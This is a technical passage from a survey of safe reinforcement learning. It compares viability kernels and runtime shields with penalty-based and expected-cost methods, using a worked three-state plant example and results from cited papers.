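A policy can be safe even if it prescribes a non-viable action in a kernel state, as long as it never visits that state. Oh et al. exclude such policies by requiring viable actions in every kernel state. They therefore admit all policies that are safe from every starting point in the kernel, a slightly smaller set than the policies that are safe from one particular starting point.

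### Safety first, then reward

This result splits the problem in two. The designer computes the kernel and its viable actions without looking at the reward, and then maximises reward over the actions that remain. Writing A(s) for the viable actions in state s, the second task is to solve

v(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a restricted set of actions, so some stationary deterministic policy is still optimal. Viability restricts the actions in each state separately, so it doesn't require the policy to randomise, as a limit on total expected cost can.

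Maximizing reward, unlike computing the kernel, also requires the transition probabilities, or enough experience to learn a good policy without them. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a safety model can leave out every feature that does not affect safety. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, these features might include the temperature and the destination. A designer can therefore sometimes compute the viable actions exactly even when the best policy is far too hard to compute.

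Oh and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can still achieve the return of the best safe policy under this division. They place a filter between the learner and the environment. It passes viable actions through and replaces the others with viable ones. The executed policy is therefore always safe, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The learner can match that return because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged. The filter and the environment together form a discounted MDP with bounded rewards, so any algorithm that converges on such MDPs also converges here. The theorem assumes that the filter is exact and does not change over time, and that every training run starts inside the kernel.

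The paper also tested filters on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The filtered learners had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered ones. A filter only removes options, so an unfiltered learner that earns less of the same reward than a filtered one has not yet found its best policy.

### Shields

A shield is a mechanism that enforces such a restriction at run time. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning.

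The method starts from a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". A program turns the rule into an automaton that tracks whether the system has violated it, and combines this automaton with a coarse model of the environment. The result is a game in which the controller must prevent violations whatever the environment does. The states from which it can do so form the winning region, which is the worst-case kernel of the combined system.

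One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres, the tank may gain 6 litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The viable actions depend on both the water level and whether the valve is still locked in its current setting. The combined state therefore includes a timer, and the whole game has 602 states.

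A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, or post-posed shield, lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices it would leave alone, and a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing any choice not on the list.

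The practical difference lies mostly in the learning algorithm. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have such versions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but it blurs the link between actions and rewards. Suppose that the learner at Home proposes "reach", the shield executes "hold" and the plant earns 1. The learner then needs a value to record for "reach":

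- If it records the reward of 1, the two actions look equally good, and the final policy may go on proposing "reach" forever.
- If it records a punishment, it will tend to avoid "reach", though nothing guarantees that it always will.

Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. The choice can also affect what the learner finds. In one of the paper's experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The learner found the best path only when it ranked three actions, instead of proposing one, and was not punished for corrections. The shield took the highest-ranked safe action. With a single proposed action, or with punishments, the learner settled on a worse path.

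The convergence guarantee also requires a fixed replacement rule. If the shield replaced "reach" with different actions as training went on, the learner would face an environment whose dynamics kept changing.

### Safety and permissiveness

Heck and colleagues state the two classical guarantees as properties of the whole set of policies:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the shield receives, the executed policy is safe.
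- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy is already safe, the shield leaves it unchanged.

Each is trivial to achieve alone. A shield that always executes "hold" is perfectly safe, and a shield that does nothing is perfectly permissive.

At zero tolerance, the shield allows an action if it is viable in the current state and replaces it otherwise. Every executed action is then viable, so the executed policy is safe. A policy that is already safe uses only viable actions, so the shield never changes it. If a policy randomises, Heck and colleagues remove the unsafe actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest. For example, if "reach" is unsafe and "hold" is safe, a policy that chooses each with equal probability becomes one that always holds.

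This rule needs no memory and no information about the policy's later actions, even though its guarantee covers an infinite future. It works because zero tolerance applies to each possible course of events separately, so a single branch with a positive chance of failure makes the policy unsafe, however cautious it is in other branches. With a positive tolerance, caution in some branches can compensate for risk in others, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then offer both guarantees in every MDP.

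Both guarantees are relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the coarse model, that action would make failure possible whatever the learner did next. The action may still be safe in the real environment. If the pump in the water-tank example never delivered more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. So even a maximally permissive shield can be quite restrictive if its model is coarse.

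A disturbance missing from the model can also push the system outside the kernel, where no action is viable. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend either preparing a fallback, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the lowest-risk action.

### The price of the restriction

The value lost to the restriction is the value of the best unrestricted policy minus the value of the best policy that uses only viable actions. This loss is never negative, and it is zero if one of the best unrestricted policies uses only viable actions.

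In the three-state example, the kernel restricts the operator to holding, so each step at Home yields 1 unit of output instead of 3. Holding forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If failure carried no penalty, always choosing "reach" would be worth about 297, so the restriction would lower the value by about 197. This loss shrinks as the penalty L grows, because the penalty lowers the value of the policies that the restriction removes.

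The main practical objection to the kernel is that it does not depend on how unlikely an accident is, so the operator would give up the same 2 units at every step even if the risk were negligible.

Two drone simulations by Koenighofer and colleagues show that the reward lost to shielding can vary. In the first, the learner had to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded learner never crashed, and it reached about the same final reward as the unshielded one after a fraction of the training. The rewards were similar because collisions carried a penalty, so a good policy would have avoided them anyway. In the second, wind could blow the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent, and the shortest route ran between buildings. A shield with zero tolerance for risk forced the drone to go around them, which lowered its final reward. Shields that tolerated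 a small risk let it fly between the buildings.

Using less than the full set Q does not always sacrifice more performance. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe consider a designer who already has a controller and wants to change its actions as little as possible. In each kernel state, the constraint must then include the viable action closest to the controller's choice and exclude every non-viable action that is at least as close. It can misclassify all other actions. In a test on a toy model of a hovering craft, their algorithm learned a constraint that fell short of the viable set by 43 per cent, but the resulting actions differed from the best viable ones by only 2 per cent of the action range on average. The craft failed four times during learning. Such a constraint is also tailored to one controller, and another controller might choose actions that the constraint misclassifies.

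### When the kernel is empty or allows only idling

The plant's kernel allows only "hold", and in other systems the kernel is empty. If a sensor can fail at any step and cause a crash that no action prevents, the first round of the recursion deletes every state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that nobody can compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirements.

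A shield is realizable if it can produce a safe action in any state of the environment, and designers should check this before deployment. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for doing so. A shield derived from the exact kernel always allows at least one action as long as the system stays inside the kernel. Hand-written rules can easily fail the check, because two sensible rules may together forbid every action in some rarely visited state.

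Lowering the requirements is only one way to enlarge a kernel. A designer can change three things.

Removing states from the failure set F can only add states to the kernel, since every policy that avoided the larger set also avoids the smaller one. If a failed plant could be repaired within a week, the owner might treat Failed as expensive rather than forbidden, and "reach" would become viable. This change is legitimate if the original failure set was too broad, but otherwise it allows policies that risk the same catastrophe by no longer counting it as a failure.

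Adding an action cannot shrink the kernel, because every old policy remains available. Suppose engineers find a way to run the plant slightly above normal load, for a reward of 2, with no possibility of overheating. The kernel still contains only Home, but the reward given up by staying in it falls from 2 units per step to 1.

The kernel depends on which recovery actions are available. "Reach" is not viable because the only action in Exposed can fail. Suppose the plant gets an emergency shutdown that always returns it from Exposed to Home but loses 500 units, as much as 500 steps of normal output. Exposed then joins the kernel, "reach" becomes viable, and the shield blocks only "retreat". Even with the shutdown losses, always choosing "reach" is now worth about 250, compared with 100 for always holding.

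By contrast, raising the success rate of "retreat" from 90 to 99.999 per cent would leave the kernel unchanged. A recovery action can enlarge the kernel only if it is certain to succeed in the model. This can be useful guidance, since a guaranteed recovery permits every action whose worst outcome it can handle. But hardly any real shutdown system is certain to work, so the benefit depends on whether engineers are willing to treat a very small failure probability as zero.

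### Damage budgets

Castellano and colleagues allow at most Δ units of damage in each run, with probability one. This limit suits systems that can tolerate some harm, such as a machine that can survive a few overloads or a battery that can survive a limited number of deep discharges. Forbidding all such events may leave the kernel empty, while limiting only their average number allows some runs to far exceed what the system can withstand.

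In their two-action example, "left" earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and "right" ends the run. The best policy depends on how many times "left" has already been chosen, which a stationary policy cannot take into account. A stationary policy that chooses "left" with probability p each time exceeds a damage budget of Δ with probability p^(Δ+1), the chance of choosing "left" Δ + 1 times in a row. With Δ = 5 and p = 0.1, this probability is one in a million, but the constraint requires it to be zero.

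If the limit instead applies to expected damage, which must not exceed 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6. It earns 5 on average, the same as the counting policy. But it causes more than 5 units of damage with probability (5/6)⁶, or in about a third of runs, whereas the counting policy always causes exactly 5.

To let a policy depend on past damage, Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget k to the state. The budget starts at Δ and drops by one with each unit of damage. A run fails if it suffers damage when k is already zero. The tolerance in this enlarged MDP is zero again, so all the results about kernels apply. There is a set of viable pairs, and stationary policies are sufficient.

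The enlarged MDP has Δ + 1 copies of every state. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, describes this as a seemingly big price, because a learner has to work out which actions are safe separately for each budget. The later paper avoids most of this work. An action that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one, so a single number is enough for each state and action: the minimal budget k*(s, a) with which taking a in s can still be safe. It satisfies

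k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where d(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers the worst outcome that chance can produce, and the minimum reflects the most careful choice afterwards. Only the possible transitions matter, as with the kernel itself. The equation has many solutions, because adding the same constant to every k* gives another one. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

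In the two-action example, "right" needs no budget, so k*(right) = 0. "Left" causes one unit of damage, after which the policy can choose "right", so k*(left) = 1 + 0 = 1. A policy is safe if it chooses "left" only while at least one unit of budget remains. In general, an action is viable in the enlarged MDP exactly when k*(s, a) ≤ k.

Budgets of this kind suit damage that a system can survive. If entering Failed counted as one unit of damage, a budget of 1 would allow the plant to fail. But suppose the plant has the reliable shutdown, failure remains forbidden, and the pipes can withstand three overheatings. Then "reach" requires a budget of 1 and "hold" requires none. The operator may choose "reach" until the third overheating and must choose "hold" from then on. On average, the third overheating comes after 3,000 uses of "reach".

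When costs are not whole numbers, the remaining budget can take a continuum of values. *Sauté RL* (2022) handles this case, including costs that a safety discount γ′ shrinks over time. It rescales the remaining budget z so that the update after a cost l is the same at every step:

z ← (z − l) / γ′.

The initial value of z is the whole budget, so one trained policy can handle several budgets. The method achieves safety by reshaping the reward to penalise any run that exceeds the budget.

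Tracking the budget does not guarantee that a policy will respect it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) also adds the running total of violations to the state, but its penalty grows only in proportion to the excess. With high probability, its algorithm keeps the total violation over T steps to roughly the order of √T. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing, and a machine that can withstand only a fixed amount of damage would not survive that.

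## Expected-value optimisation when catastrophic transitions are rare

In the three-state example, restricting the operator to the kernel rules out "reach" whatever the penalty for failure. An operator who maximises expected return weighs the penalty against the extra output, and for a wide range of penalties chooses a policy that is certain to destroy the plant eventually.

### The break-even penalty

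The operator needs to compare only two policies, always holding, which is worth 100, and always reaching. For always reaching, let v_H and v_E be the values of Home and Exposed. They satisfy

v_E = −0.1L + 0.99 × 0.9 v_H = −0.1L + 0.891 v_H

v_H = 3 + 0.99 (0.999 v_H + 0.001 v_E).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

v_H = 3 − 0.000099L + 0.98989209 v_H

v_H = (3 − 0.000099L) / 0.01010791 ≈ 296.8 − 0.0098L.

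Always reaching is therefore better whenever L is below about 20,093. Roughly, each "reach" earns 2 extra units and leads to failure once in 10,000 times, so the reward and the expected penalty balance when L is about 20,000. The penalty arrives a step later than the reward, which raises the break-even value to 20,202. Each visit to Exposed also reduces later output by an average of 10.9 units, which is equivalent to adding 109 to L and lowers the break-even value to 20,093.

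If L is 10,000, always reaching is worth about 199, nearly twice as much as holding. Yet the plant fails within 10,000 steps with probability about 0.63, since 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37, and it eventually fails with probability one. Failure takes about 10,000 steps on average, and discounting shrinks a penalty that far ahead by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Almost all the discount weight falls on the first few hundred steps, when failure is unlikely.

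The calculation treats L as a known number. A random loss with a finite mean would give the same result with the mean in place of L, but an infinite mean would leave no break-even point.

### A budget for expected cost

The operator could limit the expected cost of failure instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Suppose that entering Failed costs 1 and everything else costs nothing. The same equations give the expected discounted cost of always reaching:

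0.000099 / 0.01010791 ≈ 0.0098.

A policy of always reaching stays within a budget of 0.01 but fails almost surely, so the budget does not limit the probability of failure to 1 per cent.

The figure of 0.0098 is the probability that the plant would fail before the process ended if the process ended at random with probability 0.01 per step. The budget therefore makes sense for a plant that will run for 100 steps on average, but not for one that will run for 10,000.

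A smaller budget does not solve the problem unless it is zero. A policy that chooses "reach" with probability θ on each visit to Home has an expected discounted cost of

0.000099θ / (0.01 + 0.00010791θ),

or roughly θ/100. Every positive budget therefore leaves room for some positive θ, and every positive θ leads to failure almost surely. With a budget of 0.005, the best stationary policy reaches on about 51 per cent of visits. With a budget of 0.0001, it reaches on about 1 per cent of visits, and the plant lasts about a million steps on average. The budget affects only how long the plant lasts.

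### Averaging and discounting

The constraint averages the cost over runs and discounts it over time. Removing each feature in turn makes their different effects clear. The table shows a policy that satisfies each version of the constraint with a limit of 0.01.

| Limit of 0.01 on | Without discounting | With a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The average over runs | Reach on the first 100 visits to Home, then hold; fails with probability 0.00995 | Always reach; fails almost surely |
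| Almost every single run | Always hold; never fails | Hold for 459 steps, then always reach; fails almost surely |

A constraint on expected discounted cost allows a small share of runs to fail because it averages over runs, and discounting allows even every run to fail if the failures come late enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 incurred after 459 steps counts for less than 0.01, so even a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost of each individual run would not prevent failure from then on.

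The damage-budget example of Castellano and colleagues showed that averaging can do harm even without discounting. In a second version of that example, "left" causes damage only 60 per cent of the time. The policy that meets an average limit of 5 then chooses "left" with probability 0.89 instead of 0.83, and damage remains just as variable.

No stationary policy can use the undiscounted average budget in the three-state example, because any stationary policy that ever reaches will fail almost surely. The usual result that some stationary policy is optimal does not apply here. As Chow and colleagues state it, that result assumes that every run ends within a bounded time or that future costs are discounted.

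Discounting also affects the choice when there is no budget. As γ approaches 1, the output lost through failure counts for more, so the break-even penalty falls.

| Discount factor | Equivalent average lifetime in steps | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,093 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,011 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,993 |
| 0.99995 | 20,000 | about 0 |

For discount factors above about 0.99995, holding is better even if failure carries no penalty. The same is true if the operator maximises the long-run average reward, which weights every step equally. Holding then averages 1 per step, while a policy of always reaching averages zero because the plant eventually fails and earns nothing afterwards.

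*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem of finding safe policies to maximising an average reward, which linear programming can solve. For example, suppose each step outside Failed earns 1 and each step inside it earns 0. A run then averages 1 if it never fails and 0 if it does, so the expected average is the probability of never failing. Using the average reward removes the effect of discounting but still averages over runs.

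### Lagrangian methods

Many algorithms for constrained MDPs penalise expected cost. The Lagrangian method maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected cost. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalised reward, which standard methods can solve. The algorithm then raises λ if the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ if the cost is below it. Chow and colleagues report that this approach is prone to numerical instability and guarantees safety only in the limit, with little assurance about the policies it tries during training.

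The three-state example shows one way the method can fail. With a budget of 0.005, the correct λ is about 20,093, the break-even penalty. If λ is lower, the best policy always reaches, which exceeds the budget, and if λ is higher, it always holds, which leaves the budget unused. At the break-even value, every mixture of the two is equally good. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each λ can therefore alternate between these two policies, neither of which solves the constrained problem.

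*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk. One action is safe, and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, but it makes every other probability of taking the risky action optimal too. Strong duality, the theorem behind Lagrangian methods, guarantees that the best constrained policy is among the solutions of the penalised problem, but not that an algorithm will return it. *Safe Value Functions* concludes that penalties alone are a poor way to handle constraints that allow some risk.

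### When a finite penalty is enough

Penalties work better if the constraint allows no risk at all. In the same paper, Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can then reproduce the restriction to the kernel. They assume that:

- the dynamics are deterministic;
- rewards are bounded;
- failure is absorbing;
- every trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within some fixed time T_f.

Under these assumptions, if the penalty exceeds some threshold p*, every optimal policy is safe when started from any state in the kernel and achieves the highest expected return possible for a safe policy. Raising the penalty further does not reduce this return, because a safe policy never incurs it.

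For discrete time, the paper gives the threshold

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) + ΔR/γ − V_min ] / γ^T_f.

Here R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy anywhere in the kernel. ΔR is the highest reward of any non-viable state-action pair minus the lowest reward of any viable pair. The expression in brackets bounds what a policy could gain by leaving the kernel. The penalty may arrive as late as T_f steps after the policy leaves, so dividing by γ^T_f compensates for the discounting.

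The threshold can therefore grow exponentially with the time to failure. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward that is negative on most of the shelf and positive while the robot falls. With the shelf length, speed and discounting used in the paper's plots, the threshold is 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit of time, about 295 for five units and about 43,900 for ten.

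The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on how well the reward matches the task. In a simplified satellite model with a discount factor of 0.6, the satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only at the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 per step for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty must be about 111, because the satellite can collect rewards there while moving too fast to avoid failure.

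Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar result for deterministic systems that fail within H steps of becoming unrecoverable. Their penalty C applies at every step after failure, and it must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 23,000 for H = 1,000. Small penalties are therefore enough for systems that fail soon after losing control. In tests on four simulated robots, the authors' algorithm earned similar or higher returns than several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the safety violations. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

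Massiani and colleagues note that many smooth continuous-time models do not satisfy the limit on the time to failure, because a trajectory that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. They argue that the real systems often fail sooner than these models predict.

### Rare transitions

In a deterministic system, a policy that leaves the kernel always incurs the penalty. If "reach" always led to Exposed and "retreat" always failed, the three-state example would need no penalty, because no operator would give up 100 units of future output for an immediate 3. With random transitions, a policy can leave the kernel many times before it incurs the penalty.

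A finite penalty is still enough in any finite MDP with known probabilities. For each starting state in the kernel and each stationary deterministic policy that might fail from there, we can divide the policy's return advantage over the best safe policy, ignoring penalties, by its expected discounted failure cost. There are finitely many of these ratios, and any positive penalty above the largest makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one. In the three-state example, the ratio is 196.8/0.009794, which again gives 20,093.

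But this threshold has no upper limit as the probabilities shrink. Let h be the probability that "reach" leads to Exposed. Repeating the break-even calculation gives

L* = 20.2/h − 109.

| Probability of reaching Exposed | Penalty needed to make holding optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,911 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,093 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 201,911 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,201,911 |

No single penalty makes holding optimal for every small value of h, whereas the viability kernel is the same for all of them. A penalty of a million makes holding optimal only if h is above about 1 in 49,500. If h is one in a million, an operator who maximises expected return with that penalty will reach, and the axioms behind expected utility support that choice if the penalty and h are both correct.

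If the estimate of h is wrong, the loss in value can be large. Suppose L is a million and h is 1 in 1,000, but the operator believes h is 1 in 100,000. On that estimate, reaching is optimal as long as L is below about two million, so the operator reaches. The true value of this policy is about −9,500, compared with 100 for holding.

With a continuous range of actions, a finite penalty for overheating may not be enough to make the viable action optimal, even if the operator knows all the probabilities. Suppose the operator can choose any load a from 0 to 1, for a reward of 1 + 2a and an overheating probability of 0.001a². Only zero load is viable, because any positive load could cause overheating. But the extra reward is proportional to a and the extra risk to a², so for any finite penalty, some small positive load has a higher expected value than zero load. With a penalty of a million, this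 is true of every positive load below about 0.002.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a sufficient penalty for tasks with random transitions, no discounting and a guaranteed end. It is

(R_max − R_min) D / C,

where R_max and R_min bound the ordinary rewards, and D is the greatest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. C describes how far the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference, over all starting states, between their probabilities of ending safely. C is the smallest of these values. Any larger penalty makes an optimal policy minimise the probability of an unsafe end, because taking more risk would cost more in expected penalties than it could earn in rewards. The rarer the danger, the smaller C becomes and the larger the penalty must be. If the three-state example ends at random with probability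 0.01 per step, then D is 100 and C is 0.0098. The formula gives about 30,600, half as much again as the true threshold.

The paper also states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is too strong, because no penalty is necessary if the rewards already favour the safe route. Setting the penalty too high can slow learning, as larger penalties did in a simulated lava grid.

The paper's algorithm bases the penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated, rather than calculating C. This gap widens as the learner has accidents. In a simulated navigation task, the algorithm failed much less often than three standard methods, two of which had a cost budget of zero, but it earned less reward. It is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. In the three-state example, the value estimates would span only about 300 units before the first failure, so the algorithm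 would have to destroy the plant repeatedly before the penalty approached 20,093.

Thomas and colleagues outline how to extend their method to random transitions. The extension requires a gap between safe actions, after which some policy keeps the probability of failure below p, and dangerous actions, which lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. With non-negative rewards, their condition on the penalty can be met only if qγ^H is greater than p, and the required penalty then grows at least in proportion to 1/q. Their remark that q cannot exceed p would rule out this gap, but it is true only if some action lies exactly at the threshold p.

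The penalty can be much smaller if it applies earlier. Applying it on entering Exposed rather than Failed lowers the threshold from 20,093 to 1,989, because nine in ten visits to Exposed would otherwise go unpenalised. The threshold still grows as h shrinks. A penalty of 2 on the action "reach" itself would be enough for every positive h, because it cancels the extra reward and leaves only the risk. But to penalise exactly the non-viable actions, a designer must already know which they are, and so must have computed the kernel.

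### Entropy regularisation

Some popular learning algorithms reward a policy for behaving randomly, which helps them explore. They maximise the expected return plus α times the discounted entropy of the policy's choices, where entropy measures randomness and α is called the temperature. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/α), where q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including future entropy bonuses.

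*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty can reproduce the constrained policy exactly, because the penalised policy never gives non-viable actions zero probability. For deterministic dynamics, however, a large enough penalty brings the policy arbitrarily close to the constrained one and makes the probability of every non-viable action arbitrarily small. The policy's mode, which always takes the most likely action, becomes safe at a finite penalty. Raising the temperature weakens the penalty's effect, so a designer who raises the temperature must usually raise the penalty too.

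In the three-state example with a temperature of 1, a penalty of about 160,000 reduces the probability of "reach" to one in a million per visit. The randomised policy still fails almost surely in the long run, but a policy that always takes its most probable action, "hold", never fails.

Entropy regularisation can also give a policy a margin of safety, which the viability kernel alone does not provide. In a state with n viable actions, the entropy of a safe policy is at most log n. States with few viable actions therefore offer smaller entropy bonuses, and the optimal policy tends to avoid them.

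Massiani and colleagues tested this effect on two simulated systems. The first was a pendulum that started upright and failed if it tilted by 90 degrees or more. It was rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. The second was a one-legged hopping robot that failed if it left a healthy posture. The penalty for failure was 90 for the pendulum. For the hopper, the penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its table of settings.

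The experiment used policies trained without action noise at ten temperatures, with 25 random seeds for each. The mode of each policy was then tested in 100 episodes with uniform random noise added to its actions. The table shows the average share of episodes without failure at four of the temperatures. A noise level of 2 for the pendulum, or 1 for the hopper, is as large as the strongest available action.

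| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures generally made the policies more robust but reduced their reward. The pendulum stood more upright, further from its target, and the hopper moved more slowly or sometimes stood still. The hopper's results varied widely between seeds. At a temperature of 1, it failed in 11 per cent of episodes even without noise. The theorem guarantees a safe mode if the penalty is large enough, but it applies to the exact optimal policy in a finite model, and the neural networks only approximated an optimal policy. The tests also used frequent noise of limited size, so they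 provide little evidence about rare catastrophic transitions.

### Where expected value does better

Penalties are often easier to use than a kernel because they change only the reward. A learning algorithm can apply them without a model of the system or a grid over its states, so they are practical for systems with too many dimensions to compute an exact kernel.

Expected value can also handle trade-offs between dangers. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest giving the two different penalties. A failure set makes no such distinction. Suppose that the operator in Exposed can vent the coolant instead of retreating. This lowers the probability of plant failure from 10 to 1 per cent, but has a 2 per cent chance of polluting a river, at a loss of M. If both outcomes belong to the failure set, neither action is viable, and the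 kernel gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Ignoring differences in later output, expected value favours venting if

0.01L + 0.02M < 0.1L,

which means that M must be less than 4.5L.

Leaving pollution out of the failure set can be worse. Venting would become viable if it always saved the plant, however much it damaged the river. "Reach" would then be viable too, and the operator could pollute the river repeatedly without breaking the rule.

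When the kernel is empty, every action carries some risk, but an operator can still rank the actions by expected value. Suppose that "hold" also has a one in a million chance of leading to Exposed. The kernel, which contained Home, is now empty, although "hold" is still a thousand times less likely than "reach" to overheat the plant. The break-even penalty rises only slightly, from 20,093 to about 20,113. For any larger penalty, an operator who maximises expected return still chooses "hold".

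The size of the penalty matters more when the kernel is empty. Any penalty above the threshold leads to the same safe behaviour if the kernel is non-empty. With an empty kernel, even the most cautious policy sometimes incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty can keep changing how much reward the best policy gives up to reduce or delay failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such cases and suggest limiting the probability of failure instead.

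## Epsilon-viability: allowing a small failure probability

Exact kernels are often empty, because most real systems can fail in some way that no action completely prevents. *Of Cores* (2019), a paper on analysing large MDPs, includes a simplified model of a flight in which potentially hazardous bit flips occur with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If one such flip could bring the aircraft down, an operator who had to keep flying forever would have no viable state.

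A tiny failure probability also empties the kernel in the three-state example. Suppose that "hold" leads from Home straight to Failed with probability one in a million, and back to Home otherwise. (The leak in the previous section led to Exposed, from which the plant usually recovers.) The recursion then deletes Exposed in the first round and Home in the second. This plant would run for a million steps on average if the operator always held, yet its kernel is empty, just like that of a plant that fails every few steps.

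Epsilon-viability relaxes the requirement that failure never occur. A state is epsilon-viable over a horizon of H steps if some policy keeps the probability of failure within those steps at or below ε.

### Other uses of epsilon

Several other relaxations of viability share the letter or the name but tolerate something different.

In a continuous system, a designer may let the state stray a short distance outside the constraint set. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (2026) bounds that distance. If the velocity points out of the set by at most δ, in a sense the paper makes precise, a trajectory that starts inside the set is at most δt away from it after time t. This bound suits a soft limit, such as a temperature rating with a built-in margin, although it grows with time. The bound does not apply to the three-state example, which defines no distance between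 Exposed and Failed.

*Border Avoidance* (Goreac, 2018) uses "near-viability" and "ε-viability" for a condition on time rather than distance. For every positive ε, some control must keep the expected share of time outside the set, with later times discounted, to at most ε. The condition must hold for every ε, so the designer does not pick ε as a tolerance. For closed sets, under standard convexity assumptions, near-viability is equivalent to ordinary viability. Fixing ε at 0.01 would make the condition about as weak as the discounted cost budget of 0.01 in the previous section, which allowed the operator to reach forever.

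*Mean Viability Theorems and Second-Order Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Keller, 2022) introduces mean viability, which is weaker still because only an expected value has to stay in the set. If a reading must stay between −1 and 1, a policy that sends it to −5 or 5 with equal probability satisfies this condition. Guarantees for consecutive periods do not combine, because the second assumes that the process starts inside the set and the first ensures only that the average is inside.

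Finally, ε can measure numerical error. *A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (2012) approximates a viability kernel with discrete kernels that converge to it as ε goes to zero. More computation reduces this error but does not prevent leaks from the plant.

### The best survival probability

Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, that a system now in state s is outside the failure set and stays outside it for the next n steps. For states in F it is zero. For all other states,

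V₀(s) = 1

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ(s′).

The recursion works because the maximum probability of surviving the remaining steps depends only on the current state. After the first action, the system is in some state s′ with n steps to go, and no policy can give it a probability above Vₙ(s′) of surviving them. A policy that always picks a maximising action reaches this limit at every step.

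The epsilon-kernel is then a level set of the function:

K(ε, H) = { s : V_H(s) ≥ 1 − ε }.

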